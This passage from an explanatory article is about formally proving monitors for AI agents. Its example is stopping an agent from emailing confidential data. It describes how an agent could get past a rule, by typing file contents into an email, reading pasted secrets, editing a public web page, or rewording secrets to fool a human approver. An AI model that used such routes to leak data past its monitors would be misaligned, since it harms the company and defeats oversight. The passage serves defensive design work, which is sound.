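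This reply is convincing for grids, trains and similar systems, but it gives up much of the original ambition. A proved gatekeeper on the grid's own AI doesn't protect against another AI released without one. Under the early plan, the hope was that all powerful AI would run behind gatekeepers, but ARIA no longer counts on timely agreement to do this. Some of the programme's own targets also don't fit the original scheme. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

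### Rules for language model agents

An agent based on a language model can send emails, open files and run programs, often in settings that nobody has fully modelled. Its actions still pass through software, so a monitor can check each one against a rule. A proof about such a monitor may show only that the agent can't get around the rule, not that following the rule prevents the harm.

Suppose a company wants to ensure that its agent never sends confidential information to outsiders. The obvious rule blocks any outgoing email with a confidential file attached. Engineers could prove that every email passes through the monitor and that the monitor applies the rule correctly. But the agent could still read a confidential file and type its contents into an email, so the rule is insufficient, as the position constraint was for the car.

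A stricter rule blocks all email to outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file. To prove this rule sufficient, engineers can use a loop invariant with two parts:

> no confidential information has reached an outsider, and an agent that has not opened a confidential file holds no confidential information

If the agent begins with no confidential information, both parts of the invariant are true at the start: the agent has sent nothing confidential, and it has nothing confidential unless it has opened a confidential file. Opening a confidential file preserves the invariant because it sends nothing. The monitor permits an outgoing email only if the agent has not opened a confidential file, so a permitted email can't contain confidential information. The rule therefore works for any number of actions, whatever language model controls the agent.

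The proof assumes that confidential information reaches the agent only through files marked as confidential, and leaves only by email. The first assumption fails if a colleague pastes a secret into a chat the agent can read, and the second fails if the agent can edit a public web page. Engineers can control these routes better than the grip of a road, for example by removing the agent's access to the web, but they have to find every route.

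The stricter rule also makes the agent much less useful, because once it opens a confidential file, it can no longer email customers. The company could let an employee approve individual emails after that point. The proof would then have to assume that the employee always recognises confidential information, even when the agent has reworded it.
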